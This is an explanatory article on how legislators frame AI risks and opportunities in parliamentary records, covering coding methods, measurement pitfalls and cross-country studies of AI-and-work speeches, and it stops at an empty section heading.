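# AI risk framings in parliamentary debates and legislative records

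## What a framing is and what legislative records contain

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular subject in parliaments, where speakers describe different dangers. One member may warn about unemployment and another about face-scanning cameras, while a witness at a committee hearing may talk about human extinction. Researchers call these descriptions framings. They count framings in speeches, hearings, public consultations and bills to learn which worries get attention and who raises them. Some also ask whether the framing of a risk affects the laws that follow.

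Much of this research starts from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993). Under this definition, to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable or memorable, so as to promote a particular view of an issue. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four in any one text. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, in which journalists treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels' atheism and recommended particular solutions.

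Framing can affect people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Among those who read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. Among those who read that "400 people will die" under the same programme, 22% chose it. Entman also warns that a frame found in a text may not influence its readers, because they bring their own beliefs. Legislative records preserve the text but contain very little about its effect on listeners.

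Sociologists who study protest movements divide framing into three tasks, which *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) describes. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and whom to blame for it, prognostic framing proposes a solution, and motivational framing gives people a reason to join in. Benford and Snow introduced the scheme in 1988, and *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) applies the first two tasks to parliamentary speech about AI and work. In this usage, a diagnostic frame is the part of a framing that identifies the problem or benefit, for example that AI threatens jobs, and a response frame is the part that proposes what to do. Chueri and Törnberg distinguish four responses: regulating or restricting the technology, investing in its adoption, training workers, and compensating people who lose out.

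Two members can share a diagnosis and still want opposite things, which is the main reason to code the parts of a framing separately. Benford and Snow report some evidence that naming a problem narrows the solutions that seem reasonable. For instance, the members of the European Parliament studied in *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) went from acknowledging bias in AI to calling for regulation. But people who agree on the problem may still disagree about who or what is to blame. Peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war but quarrelled over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers.

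### Four risks and one opportunity

Most of what legislators say about the dangers of AI fits one of four framings, and a fifth covers AI's potential benefits. The sample sentences are invented.

- Catastrophic framing describes AI as a possible cause of mass death, human extinction or loss of human control. "The engineers who build these systems cannot promise us that they will be able to switch them off, and some of them think we could all die of it."
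- Labour framing describes AI by its effects on jobs, pay, skills or control at work. "Four hundred people in my district answer phones for an insurance company, and by next spring a program will do it."
- Privacy framing presents AI as a threat to personal data or as a means of surveillance. "A landlord can now run a tenant's face through a database that the tenant has never heard of."
- Bias framing presents AI as treating groups of people unfairly. "Two women with the same income asked for the same loan, and the software turned down the one with the foreign surname."
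- Opportunity framing presents AI as a source of growth, productivity or national strength. "Every month we spend worrying is a month of investment that goes to our competitors."

Framing categories can overlap. Software that tracks a warehouse worker's movements fits under both labour and privacy, and a hiring tool that marks down older applicants fits under both jobs and bias. Chueri and Törnberg handle such overlap by allowing each speech a primary and a secondary diagnostic frame, so one speech can count as both threat and opportunity. A researcher who allows only one label per speech has to choose, and the choice changes the totals for each frame.

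### The records and who speaks in them

The legislative record consists of floor speeches, committee hearings, consultation submissions, bills, amendments and votes. The speakers differ from one part to another, as do the people who decide who gets to speak.

In a floor debate, elected members and ministers address the full chamber. Party groups often control the speaking time, so a party that finds AI awkward can say little about it, and its silence is hard to tell from indifference. In the German Bundestag, party groups divide the time roughly by size and name their own speakers, whereas in the British House of Commons the Speaker calls on members who wish to talk. Transcripts also contain a lot of procedural talk, which is why Chueri and Törnberg drop procedural remarks and everything the chair says. Members of the US Congress can also insert remarks into the official record that they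 never delivered.

At hearings, company executives, academics, union officers and civil servants testify before a committee and answer its members' questions. In the US Congress, the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets to invite at least one. If extinction comes up often in hearings, the choice of witnesses may be the reason, so it helps to count witnesses' statements separately from members' questions.

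In a consultation, a ministry, agency or committee publishes questions and anyone may answer. Respondents select themselves, which favours organisations with staff to write submissions. The questions also steer the answers, so a questionnaire on copyright will draw few responses about extinction. Some studies pool several kinds of source. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, gathered 6,421 statements by German parties, interest groups, scientific experts and officials from parliamentary debates, consultations and newspapers. Pooling includes a wider range of speakers, but any percentage of the pooled total then depends on how many statements came from each source.

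A bill is a text with no individual speaker. Its sponsors and drafters write provisions, which are single rules such as a duty to label AI-generated images, and nearly all of these are responses to a problem. The diagnosis of the problem, if the bill has one, appears in the opening "findings" of an American bill or the recitals of a European one. A roll-call vote lists each member's vote by name but not their reasons, and a member who votes yes may dislike many of the provisions. Legislatures also settle many questions by voice or show of hands, which leaves no individual record.

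### Turning texts into counts

Coding means assigning each text to categories by a written rule. Before researchers can code speeches about AI, they have to find them, usually with a list of keywords. A short list misses relevant speeches, while a long one retrieves irrelevant ones. Chueri and Törnberg used a broad multilingual list because false hits can be removed later, but speeches missed by the search can't be recovered. Their search retrieved 19,411 speeches, of which 5,317 concerned AI and work. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) searched newspapers with a narrower list. They left out the abbreviations "AI" and "KI" (its German equivalent) because these produced too many false hits, such as authors' initials.

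Keyword searches also return speeches that are hardly about AI. In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar, a researcher at the University of Ljubljana, found a British member of parliament who had simply listed "machine learning, AI, the internet of things and so on". Pretnar Žagar then kept only the sentences that contained the search terms. This removed the unrelated material, but also so much context that the remaining sentences were hard to understand without the full speeches.

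Topic models find words that tend to occur together, without needing categories in advance. They treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a mixture of words. The researcher sets the number of topics and then has to work out what each one is about. *Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013) warns that automated methods are "no substitute for careful thought". *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (Kubli, 2025) notes the common complaints that topics can be hard to interpret and that they change with the number chosen. A more serious problem for studying framings is that a topic built around "data", "patient" and "health" will include both speeches that warn of leaked records and speeches that praise data sharing.

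Human coders read each text against a codebook, a set of definitions with rules for hard cases. They can catch irony and quotation, but they are too slow to code a million speeches. Researchers have therefore turned to language models, which receive the text and the written instructions and return a label. Chueri and Törnberg gave their model each speech in its original language but withheld the speaker's party family (a group of parties in different countries with similar ideology, such as greens or social democrats). With that information, the model might have labelled a green speech based on what greens usually say.

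When a language model does the coding, small choices, such as which model to use or how to word the prompt, can change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which is named after this problem, repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models. Even the best models of the time led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the 2,361 hypotheses tested, and small models did so for about half. More accurate models erred less often but did not eliminate the risk.

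### Measuring agreement

The standard way to check a language model's coding is to have people code a sample and compare the results. Suppose a person and a model code the same 100 speeches about AI, marking those with a labour framing. The person marks 20 and the model marks 24. They have 16 marked speeches in common, and both leave 72 unmarked, so they agree on 88 of the 100.

Some of that agreement is luck. If the model had scattered its 24 marks at random, the two would still have agreed on about 65.6 speeches: 4.8 that both marked (20% × 24%) and 60.8 that neither did (80% × 76%). Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders get from luck towards perfect agreement:

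κ = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The F1 score instead takes the person's labels as correct and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's marks that are right, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the person's marks that the model found, 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

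Raw agreement is nearly useless for a rare framing. If 2 speeches in 100 mention extinction and the model misses both, its labels still match the person's on 98% of the speeches, but kappa and F1 are both zero.

Chueri and Törnberg report a kappa of 0.947 between their model and the lead human coder on whether a speech concerns AI and work. Kappa fell to 0.679 on 190 deliberately difficult speeches, with a second coder. For the frames themselves, the F1 scores on the main sample were 0.893 for diagnosis and 0.878 for response. These scores are strong, but they pool all the categories, so the model could code a rare one badly without changing them much. They also cover only the speeches that both the human coder and the model considered relevant.

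Human coders also disagree with each other. Kubli had two research assistants code 1,250 sentences from European Parliament debates on AI and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.73 on whether a sentence framed AI at all and 0.60 on which frame it used. Kubli then tested a language model on only the 996 sentences on which the coders agreed. This test is easier than labeling the full set of debates, which includes ambiguous sentences.

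### The base of a percentage

The base of a share is the total it is taken from. In a hypothetical legislature that hears 1,000 speeches in a year, 20 concern AI. Of those 20, 8 mention jobs and 1 mentions extinction.

| Base | Jobs | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 speeches | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| The 20 speeches about AI | 40% | 5% |
| The 9 mentions of either risk | 89% | 11% |

All the figures are correct, so a headline writer could report either that extinction is nearly absent from the chamber or that it comes up in one AI speech out of twenty. The eight-to-one ratio of jobs to extinction is the same whichever base is used, so comparing framings within one study is safer than comparing a single percentage across studies. The choice of base also affects trends. If 40 of next year's 1,000 speeches are about AI and 2 of those 40 mention extinction, its share of all speeches doubles while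 its share of AI speeches stays the same.

To measure attention, Chueri and Törnberg divide both AI speeches and AI-and-work speeches by all speeches, and they also divide AI-and-work speeches by AI speeches. For framings, the denominator is either the number of speeches with at least one clear diagnosis or response, or the total number of response mentions. Because a speech can contain two frames, the shares of speeches can add up to more than 100%.

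The unit of counting also affects the results. One sentence about extinction in a 200-sentence speech counts as a full hit if the unit is the speech, but as only 0.5% of the speech if the unit is the sentence, as it is for Kubli. A change in the search rule can also look like a change in the debate. For British speeches up to July 2022, the University of Helsinki project included every debate that used the search terms. From December 2022, it included only debates with AI in the title, which are likely to contain fewer passing mentions.

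### Mentions, endorsements and broad labels

A member may mention a risk only to dismiss it, as in "We keep hearing that the machines will kill us all, and meanwhile nobody asks about wages in call centres." A keyword count would record one mention of catastrophe and one of labour, though the speaker accepts only the second risk. Members also quote opponents, read out constituents' letters and put questions to ministers. Pretnar Žagar found that "data" and "use" often appeared near "AI" in the British debates, but could not tell from the counts whether speakers wanted data used more, less or more carefully.

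Zai and colleagues code the frame and the speaker's position separately, since people can use the same frame to argue for or against a technology. Speakers who use a bias framing usually criticize the software, but a member could also argue that software would be fairer than a human official. When they compared their hand coding of news articles with an automated analysis, the program identified topics fairly well but missed individual positions. It also overcounted politicians because it picked out every name in an article, including people the journalist only wrote about.

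Broad labels lose information even when the coding is accurate. The scheme that Zai and colleagues use has six frames, and the four risks fall under four different ones: extinction under the negative side of "boon and bane", privacy under "progress", job loss under "economic consequences", and bias under "ethics and morality", along with every other moral question. These frames are reasonable for comparing AI with earlier technologies, but the total for "ethics and morality" is not an estimate of how often anyone mentioned bias.

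Kubli's categories show how specific risks can be lost when frames are consolidated. A language model proposed 83 candidate frames for the European Parliament debates, and human review cut them to 11, including "AI Ethics", "AI Risks", "AI Concerns" and "No Frame". None of the 11 is specific to privacy, bias or jobs, although "AI Impact on Work" is one of Kubli's examples of what the model might propose. A member worried about leaked medical records and a member worried about extinction would both be counted under "AI Risks".

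## Counting AI issues in floor debates across countries

### How often AI comes up

The easiest thing to measure is whether a legislature has discussed AI at all. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), researchers searched the minutes of legislatures in 73 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. They counted 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21.3%. The 2024 total was more than nine times the 2016 total.

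Stanford counts one mention for each legislative session in which AI comes up, however often. A session spent entirely on AI counts the same as one in which a single member brings it up during a debate on fisheries. The University of Helsinki project on the British Parliament collected 501 speeches from 40 sessions that had AI in the title, which would add at most 40 mentions under Stanford's rule. A parliament's score would barely change if it moved from passing remarks to long debates.

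Stanford HAI reports raw totals rather than rates. Spain had 314 mentions in 2024, Ireland 145 and Australia 123, which together made up about 31% of the total. Their members may be unusually interested in AI, but a parliament's count can also be higher because it meets more often or stores committee minutes alongside floor debates. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and publishes no full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's annual report, which limits China to one mention a year. Eighteen of the 75 places had no mentions in 2024.

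Searching for "artificial intelligence" probably undercounts some risks more than others. The search misses members who attack facial recognition, a welfare algorithm or ChatGPT without using that phrase. Complaints about surveillance and unfair decisions often concern one particular system, so the search is likely to miss more of them than of speeches about national AI strategy.

Attention to AI was growing well before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracks mentions of AI and machine learning from 2011 to 2020. Its counts for the US Congress and the British Parliament were still rising in 2020, though the Canadian count fell. This series and the newer one use different search terms, so they cannot be joined. The newer series stops at 2024 because the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead tracks AI laws in the G20 countries and witnesses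 at US congressional hearings.

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI also compared mentions with the number of AI laws each country passed between 2016 and 2024. Countries whose legislatures talked more about AI generally passed more AI laws, with exceptions such as Belgium, Portugal and Russia. Some of the correlation comes from debates on the bills themselves, since each session counts as a mention. The comparison also doesn't distinguish between members worrying about AI and members celebrating it.

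### What four legislatures talked about

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyses the content of official transcripts from the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024. It combines close reading with language-processing software, which can find patterns across a large collection.

In all four legislatures, talk about AI rose steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise. Members of Congress stressed defence, while speakers in Singapore linked AI to economic innovation and workforce development. Members of the European Parliament focused on ethical governance. Swiss members said little about AI and mostly discussed its regulation.

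Few of these labels identify a danger. "Regulation" and "workforce development" are responses that fit several diagnoses. A Singaporean minister who announces retraining courses may expect AI to destroy jobs or may want more programmers. Defence is a policy area, where a member can describe AI as a weapon to acquire or to fear. "Ethics" comes closest to a diagnosis, but it can cover biased loan software, police face-scanning and a drone that picks its own targets. Growth in talk of ethics and regulation could therefore come from concern about privacy, bias, catastrophe or all three. Chueri and Törnberg, who coded speeches on AI and work from 33 parliaments, avoided this problem by recording the diagnosis and the response separately.

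Some of the national differences probably come from how the legislatures work. Singapore's ministers sit in Parliament and defend their programmes there, so the government's plans for skills and growth take up floor time. American cabinet secretaries do not take part in floor debates, but Congress passes a defence authorization bill every year, which gives members a regular occasion to talk about military AI. The European Parliament considered the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, from 2021 to 2024.

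Contract spending fits the American emphasis on defence. In Stanford HAI's data on public contracts for AI, the Department of Defense accounts for about 75% of US spending, whereas defence made up 0.84% of European AI tenders in 2023. But the US government gave out nearly four times as much in AI research grants as in contracts between 2013 and 2023 ($19.7 billion against $5.2 billion), and the largest share of the grants came from the health department. An emphasis on medicine in Congress would therefore also have fit the spending figures.

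### The effect of ChatGPT

A rise in four different legislatures at about the same time suggests a common cause, and the release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. Singapore and Switzerland are outside the EU and had no AI Act to vote on, yet talk about AI surged there too. For the European Parliament, it is harder to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the legislative schedule. The Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act in June 2023 and on the final text in March 2024, and members would have talked about regulation in those debates even if ChatGPT had not been released.

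Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found much less change in the European Parliament. The German internet research centre CAIS summarises their study in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They examined parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 for policy narratives, the stories politicians tell about a problem, with a setting, characters and a plot. These stories stayed much the same throughout, including after the release of ChatGPT. Their characters were mainly heroes and beneficiaries. In these stories, politicians expressed confidence that good policy could govern AI and called for coordinated regulation. Some stories dealt with specific uses, such as security and surveillance, and others with global competition.

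The two results can both be true. If a chamber hears ten speeches one year arguing that AI is risky but that a good law can control it, and a hundred two years later, talk about regulation has grown tenfold while the narrative has stayed the same. The starting dates also differ. By 2020, members of the European Parliament were already preparing for AI legislation, so a turn towards ethics and regulation that began earlier would show up in data starting in 2014 but not in data starting in 2020.

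Goldmann's *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments* compares the European Parliament with the German Bundestag. She hand-coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 European documents from 2020 to 2024 and 25 German ones from 2018 to 2024. In both parliaments the most common type was the "story of control", in which a speaker admits that AI brings problems but presents them as manageable through policy. The second most common type in the European Parliament was a story of rising, in which things get better, while in the Bundestag it was a story of decline.

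These findings are preliminary and come from only 43 documents, so a few long debates could explain why the second most common story differs between the two parliaments. The German documents also start two years earlier. Control stories are the most common in both parliaments, which is less likely to be due to chance and affects how to read any count of risk talk. A speaker who tells a control story mentions a danger and promises a remedy. A coder who marks the danger will record a worried speech, although the speaker may have meant to reassure.

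### Britain year by year

In the University of Helsinki project, Pretnar Žagar searched British parliamentary speeches from 2015 to July 2022 and found 1,025 speeches containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". More than 250 of them date from 2018, though many of these mention AI only in passing. The House of Lords had appointed a committee on AI in 2017, and the government debated the committee's report in 2018. The report later served as the basis for a £1 billion deal to support the AI industry.

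Pretnar Žagar used word enrichment to see how the content changed. This method picks out words that are much more frequent in one year than in the whole collection. The 2022 results mix two data sources and are less reliable than the rest.

| Year | What marked British debates that mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Only four documents, with references to Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England |
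| 2016 | Robots and the "fourth industrial revolution" |
| 2017 | Automation and its consequences |
| 2018 | Healthcare and the use of data |
| 2019 | Healthcare, after a report on digital technology in medicine |
| 2020 | Covid-19 |
| 2021 | Defence, including the AUKUS pact with Australia and the United States |
| 2022 | A company whose practices broke data protection law, according to the Information Commissioner |
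| 2023 | The AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted in November |
| 2024 (to April) | Legislation, the duties of AI developers and labels for AI-generated content |

Most of these entries follow outside events, such as a report, a pandemic, a military pact or a regulator's ruling. A researcher who sampled only one year would conclude that British members saw AI as a defence matter if the year was 2021, or as a health matter if it was 2019. The national priorities that Suter and colleagues describe could also reflect events in the period sampled, although that period covers eleven years of speeches.

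Word enrichment misses worries that come up every year, because they don't stand out in any one year. Pretnar Žagar's other method is better at finding them. Software turned each sentence that mentions AI into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to sentences with similar wording. A second program plotted the sentences on a flat map, and a third sorted them into groups. Speeches rarely fall into neat groups by themselves, so she set the number of groups at four.

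Up to 2022, the groups were healthcare, data protection bills, Brexit and industry. Close reading showed that much of the talk was about keeping Britain's industrial advantage, which is an opportunity framing. Only the data protection group clearly relates to a risk, and the grouping does not show how many members were worried. "Work" was among the most common words in the full speeches, but jobs did not form a group.

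When Pretnar Žagar repeated the analysis for December 2022 to April 2024, healthcare and data protection remained, Brexit had become part of a broader topic of Europe and defence, and a new group about the risks of AI appeared. She links the new group to the Safety Summit. But part of the change may come from the switch to debates with AI in the title, because members are more likely to discuss AI's dangers in those than in a debate about hospitals that mentions AI once. If she had applied the same title rule to the Lords report debate of 2018, a risk group might have appeared there too.

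### Agreement in the Nordic countries

Swedish members of parliament rarely raised AI risks before ChatGPT. For a doctoral thesis, the social scientist Frans af Malmborg examined debates in the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, from 2016 to 2022. In the University of Agder's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* (2025), he reports "almost no voices pointing out challenges related to privacy, labour rights or climate." All the parties wanted more AI, treated its arrival as inevitable, and left control of it to the market and the EU.

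The agreement hid some differences. Af Malmborg gives the example of a liberal who argued that AI creates growth and an environmentalist who thought it could free up time for workers. Both speeches would count as opportunity framings, but a government would measure success by output if it believed the first and by shorter working weeks if it believed the second.

Af Malmborg argues that parties that disagree over taxes agree about AI because Nordic politicians took their ideas from the EU. The EU held that Europe lags behind China and the United States and must invest heavily to catch up, a view he thinks industry largely shaped. National politicians then added local detail, such as references to Volvo and Ikea in Sweden. Af Malmborg (2023) followed the European Commission's policy process from its first communication on AI to its concrete proposal, and showed how officials used different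 kinds of narrative to build up AI as a policy area.

Af Malmborg and Trondal report in *Discursive framing and organizational venues* that EU language about AI entered Nordic public documents, but to an extent that varied between countries. They attribute the variation to differences in what national administrations were equipped to do. One of them describes most Nordic AI policy as copied from the EU, but their joint work suggests that the copying was uneven. Governments can therefore use the same language about AI and adopt different policies.

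The Swedish finding rests on one researcher's reading of the debates, and "almost no voices" is his judgement rather than a count. Other research supports it in part. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, describes the parliament as relatively silent on AI and the EU as the place where regulation was happening. If members rarely discussed AI, they had few occasions to object to it. The contrast with Britain is still striking, since data protection was a main theme in British debates during the same years. Af Malmborg notes that more critical voices have emerged since 2022, so his result applies only to the years before ChatGPT.

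### Risks outside the four framings

Politicians' concerns about AI extend beyond catastrophic, labour, privacy and bias risks. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examined how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the time of ChatGPT's release and the AI Act. These sources emphasised cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and harms that occur at scale. A codebook with only the four risks would put most of this under "other". Extinction also came up in the European debate. *EU AI Act passed vote in plenary meeting*, an account by someone who watched the June 2023 session, expresses surprise at how many speakers mentioned it.

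By 2026 the European worry about falling behind had become a risk framing of its own. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026) reports that on 19 May the Parliament's main political groups warned that the EU depends on foreign companies for advanced AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Conservatives, social democrats, liberals and the Left all called for a new European strategy. They described this dependence as a threat, but their response was investment, which usually goes with the opportunity framing. Af Malmborg found a similar argument in the EU's optimistic years, when the reason to invest was that Europe might miss out on growth.

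## Jobs and work: coded speeches from 33 parliaments

Fear of falling behind leads naturally to calls for investment, but fear of job losses could lead to several policies. Studies of earlier automation linked the risk of losing a job to demands for compensation, such as better unemployment benefits. Political scientists therefore had reason to expect parties to compete over benefits again. In a study published in September 2026, Chueri and Törnberg instead expected parties to argue over whether to speed up AI adoption or restrict it, because nobody yet knows who will lose from AI.

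### From 1.5 million speeches to 5,317

Chueri and Törnberg collected official transcripts from 33 national parliaments, including those of Germany, Japan, Kenya, Chile and the United States, for January 2023 to April 2026. They could only use parliaments whose records separate speeches and identify the speakers, so the 33 are not a random sample. For parliaments with two chambers, they used lower-house floor debates. They collected 1,514,950 speeches in total, not counting procedural talk.

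Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, then sorted the 19,411 speeches found by the keyword search. It marked a speech as directly relevant if the speaker explicitly connected AI or automation to matters such as jobs, wages, skills or control at work, and as indirectly relevant if the connection was looser, for example through productivity.

| Speeches | Number | Share of all speeches | Share of keyword hits |
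|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,514,950 | 100% | |
| Found by keyword | 19,411 | 1.28% | 100% |
| About AI and work | 5,317 | 0.35% | 27% |
| Directly about AI and work | 3,076 | 0.20% | 16% |

The 27% is a share of keyword hits, not exactly of speeches about AI, because the broad list also covered automation and algorithms and let in some false hits. The 5,317 speeches are few in absolute terms, about four a month per parliament if spread evenly, but Taiwan and Singapore gave the subject the largest share of their debates.

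Speeches on AI and work tripled as a share of all speeches, though, from about 0.19% in 2023 to about 0.57% in the first four months of 2026. These figures are the product of two shares: keyword hits rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of all speeches, and the share of those hits that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. The growing focus on work contributed slightly more to the increase than the general growth in talk about AI.

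Gemini also coded the diagnoses and responses, including "enablement and investment", which means promoting and funding AI's adoption. It had to point to a claim in the speech for each one. For example, it coded a 2025 speech by a member of Canada's New Democratic Party as compensation because the speaker said AI could replace workers and linked this to employment insurance.

Chueri and Törnberg checked Gemini's coding against 728 human-coded speeches. One person coded 538 of them. That coder agreed with 96.9% of Gemini's "relevant" labels, and Gemini found 95.7% of the speeches the coder marked as relevant. The other 190 speeches were chosen to be difficult, and Gemini agreed with the second coder on the relevance of 85.8% of them. On the 114 difficult speeches that both considered relevant, the F1 score was 0.891 for diagnosis (whether the speaker is worried) and 0.828 for response (what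 the speaker wants done), so response is evidently harder to classify.

### Separating party from country

Adding up each party family's speeches across countries could mislead. Members in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy talk about AI and work in relatively threatening terms, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany strongly emphasise opportunity. If a family had most of its speeches in the first group of countries, it would look more pessimistic than it is.

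Chueri and Törnberg therefore grouped the speeches into cells, each containing one party's speeches in one country and one year. For each cell *i* they counted the eligible speeches, *n*, and those that contained a given frame, *y*. They then fitted this model:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

logit(pᵢ) = α + δ(year) + γ(party family) + u(country) + v(party)

The first line treats the cell's speeches as independent, each with probability *p* of containing the frame, so a party with 200 speeches counts for more than a party with two. The logit in the second line is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when *p* is 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. The model calculates it by adding adjustments for the year, party family, country and individual party to a baseline, α.

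The country and party adjustments are random intercepts, so the model assumes they follow a common bell curve. This pulls the estimates for parties with little data towards the average. If a small party gave only three speeches on AI and work, all of them alarmed, the raw share would be 100%, but the model's estimate would be lower. The term of interest is γ, the difference between party families that remains after the other adjustments.

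The party comparisons below include only speeches with a clear diagnosis, so they leave out speeches that describe AI's effects neutrally.

### Threat or opportunity

Party families barely differ in how much they talk about AI and work, but they differ a great deal in what they say about it. Liberals talk about it most, and greens and the radical left least, but the margins of error overlap.

| Party family | Speeches with a threat diagnosis | Speeches with an opportunity diagnosis | Main response |
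|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More than opportunity | Less than threat | Regulation and enablement about equal |
| Social democrats | About as many as opportunity | About as many as threat | Enablement and investment |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives, radical right | Around a third | 80–86% | Enablement and investment |

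Chueri and Törnberg also grouped the speeches within each frame by similarity, using short summaries written by Gemini, and people then named the groups. Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of the threat talk, and control at work another 19.5%. More than a quarter was about having too little AI or too few people able to use it, split between falling behind in the AI economy (14.8%) and skills gaps (12.5%).

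Talk of AI's opportunities falls mainly into two categories: national competitiveness and innovation (37.8%), and productivity, new jobs and relief from labour shortages (34.9%). The second category concerns workplaces, as when a member expects AI to fill vacancies in nursing homes, but a member who wants the country to lead in AI may say little about jobs.

A second study, *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets* (Hunter, 2026), had similar findings on ideology and also covered speech outside parliaments. It analysed interviews, speeches and debates by party members in the wealthy democracies of the OECD between 2016 and 2025. Ideology significantly affected both how concerned party members were about job losses and whether they thought governments should regulate AI to protect workers.

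### What speakers want done

Enablement and investment accounts for 55.2% of the responses Gemini recorded, regulation and restriction for 21.8%, training for 20.6% and compensation for 2.3%. Enablement includes data centres and industrial strategy, public investment in growth, support for firms that adopt AI, and better technology in public services. Left-wing parties have traditionally favoured public investment, which may be why greens and social democrats call for it even while they warn about jobs.

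Speakers who mainly see AI as a threat lean towards regulation, while those who mainly see an opportunity overwhelmingly want enablement. This helps explain the middle position of the social democrats, which is an average of two groups and describes neither very well. Some members describe AI as a danger to workers and want rules, and others talk about modernisation and want investment.

Party families propose training at similar rates, probably because it suits almost any view of AI. Training can mean helping an office worker change careers, educating more AI researchers or teaching children new skills. In a 2025 speech, a British Labour politician acknowledged that AI would displace people and offered free AI training, but a conservative who expects no job losses could support the same courses.

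Compensation came up surprisingly rarely, given the older research. Chueri and Törnberg defined it broadly, to include income support, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income, but found only 125 mentions in 33 parliaments over more than three years. About two thirds concerned income support and the rest shorter hours. Robot taxes and schemes for sharing productivity gains were largely absent. When they restricted the analysis to the 3,076 directly relevant speeches, compensation's share rose somewhat but stayed far below that of training.

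Legislators do argue about compensation in other debates. Procházka's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Shared Prosperity in an Age of Intelligent Machines*, analysed speeches in 24 European parliaments from 2015 to 2022. It includes 4,878 speeches that took a side on basic income and 22,968 that took a side on progressive taxation. Members rarely offer these policies as an answer to AI.

Part of the reason may be that people who expect to lose from AI don't yet form a group with distinct demands. In a British survey, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, found that 24% of workers expected AI to harm their prospects and 10% expected to gain. The two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree, but differed over immigration and over spending on education and training. A party that promised redistribution would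 therefore not appeal more to the expected losers than to the expected winners.

### Why copyright leads the talk of regulation

Copyright, the creative industries and the media account for the largest share of members' calls for regulation (36.1%), followed by safeguards against job losses (27.2%) and rules designed to leave room for innovation (23.7%). Software that manages workers, protections for platform workers and human oversight together make up only 13.0%. Since regulation is 21.8% of all responses, this last group is less than 3% of the total, almost as rare as compensation.

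Chueri and Törnberg call copyright a legacy concern that generative AI has revived. A company may train an image generator on an illustrator's drawings without paying her, and the generator may then compete with her for commissions, so a speech about copyright easily becomes one about livelihoods. Copyright also gives legislators an existing law to amend, whereas a member who wants to limit how an algorithm assigns shifts often has to propose a new one.

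The parliamentary timetable also affects how often members debate AI. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Bill went back and forth between the two Houses over AI and copyright in the spring of 2025, and the Commons had to debate the Lords' amendments each time they came back. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), the official record of the 22 May debate, contains 65 contributions by 21 speakers. At the next debate, on 3 June, Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, joked that he saw "a similar cast to our previous debates", according to Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025).

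One such bill can noticeably affect an international total. If 125 mentions of compensation are 2.3% of all responses, there were about 5,400 responses. Roughly 1,200 of these were for regulation, and about 430 of those concerned copyright. If all 65 contributions on 22 May had counted towards the 430, that one afternoon would account for 15% of them. The true share must be lower, because the Speaker opened with a procedural statement and a minister defending the government's bill may not have called for regulation. But the Commons held several of these debates, so the bill's total share could be higher than that of a single afternoon.

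The small share for workplace software may also reflect who has the power to regulate it. The EU's AI Act already classifies AI for recruitment, task assignment and workplace monitoring as high-risk. Members of national parliaments in the EU therefore have less to decide, and the European Parliament, which debated the Act, is not among the 33.

### Government and opposition

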